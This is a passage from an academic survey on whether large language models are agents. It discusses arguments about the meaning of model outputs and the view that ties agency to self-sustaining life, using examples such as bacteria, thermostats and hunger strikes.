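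Other arguments concern whether language models' words have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. Lederman and Mahowald suggest reasoning in the other direction, from apparent reference to intentions. Models sometimes seem to use a new name to refer to something new, which would be easy to explain if they had intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a third view, that a model's words have meaning because the model relies on a correspondence between its internal states and the world. It replies that a model could rely on this correspondence without doing so intentionally, and finds no strong evidence of genuine agency in AI systems.

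The most demanding requirement comes from philosophers who connect agency with life. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde defined an agent as a self-sustaining system that regulates its interactions with its surroundings and thereby helps to sustain itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an agent in this sense. It will die if it does not feed, so things can go well or badly for it whatever anyone else wants. Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argued in 2024 that language models do not meet this requirement, because they do not produce and maintain themselves and their goals are not their own.

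This view offers an answer to Frankfurt's question about what makes a spider's leg movements the spider's own. It also explains why a thermostat has no goals, since a cold room is bad for the people in it but not for the thermostat. But people intentionally do things that threaten their survival, such as going on hunger strike. Barandiaran and his co-authors can say that an agent has to sustain itself, but that not every action has to help it do so. That makes it less clear why something that never had to keep itself alive could not be settled on a plan and carry it out. The causal theory does not require an agent to be alive, so its defenders would need a separate reason to add that condition, such as an argument that nothing can represent a goal unless something is at stake for it.
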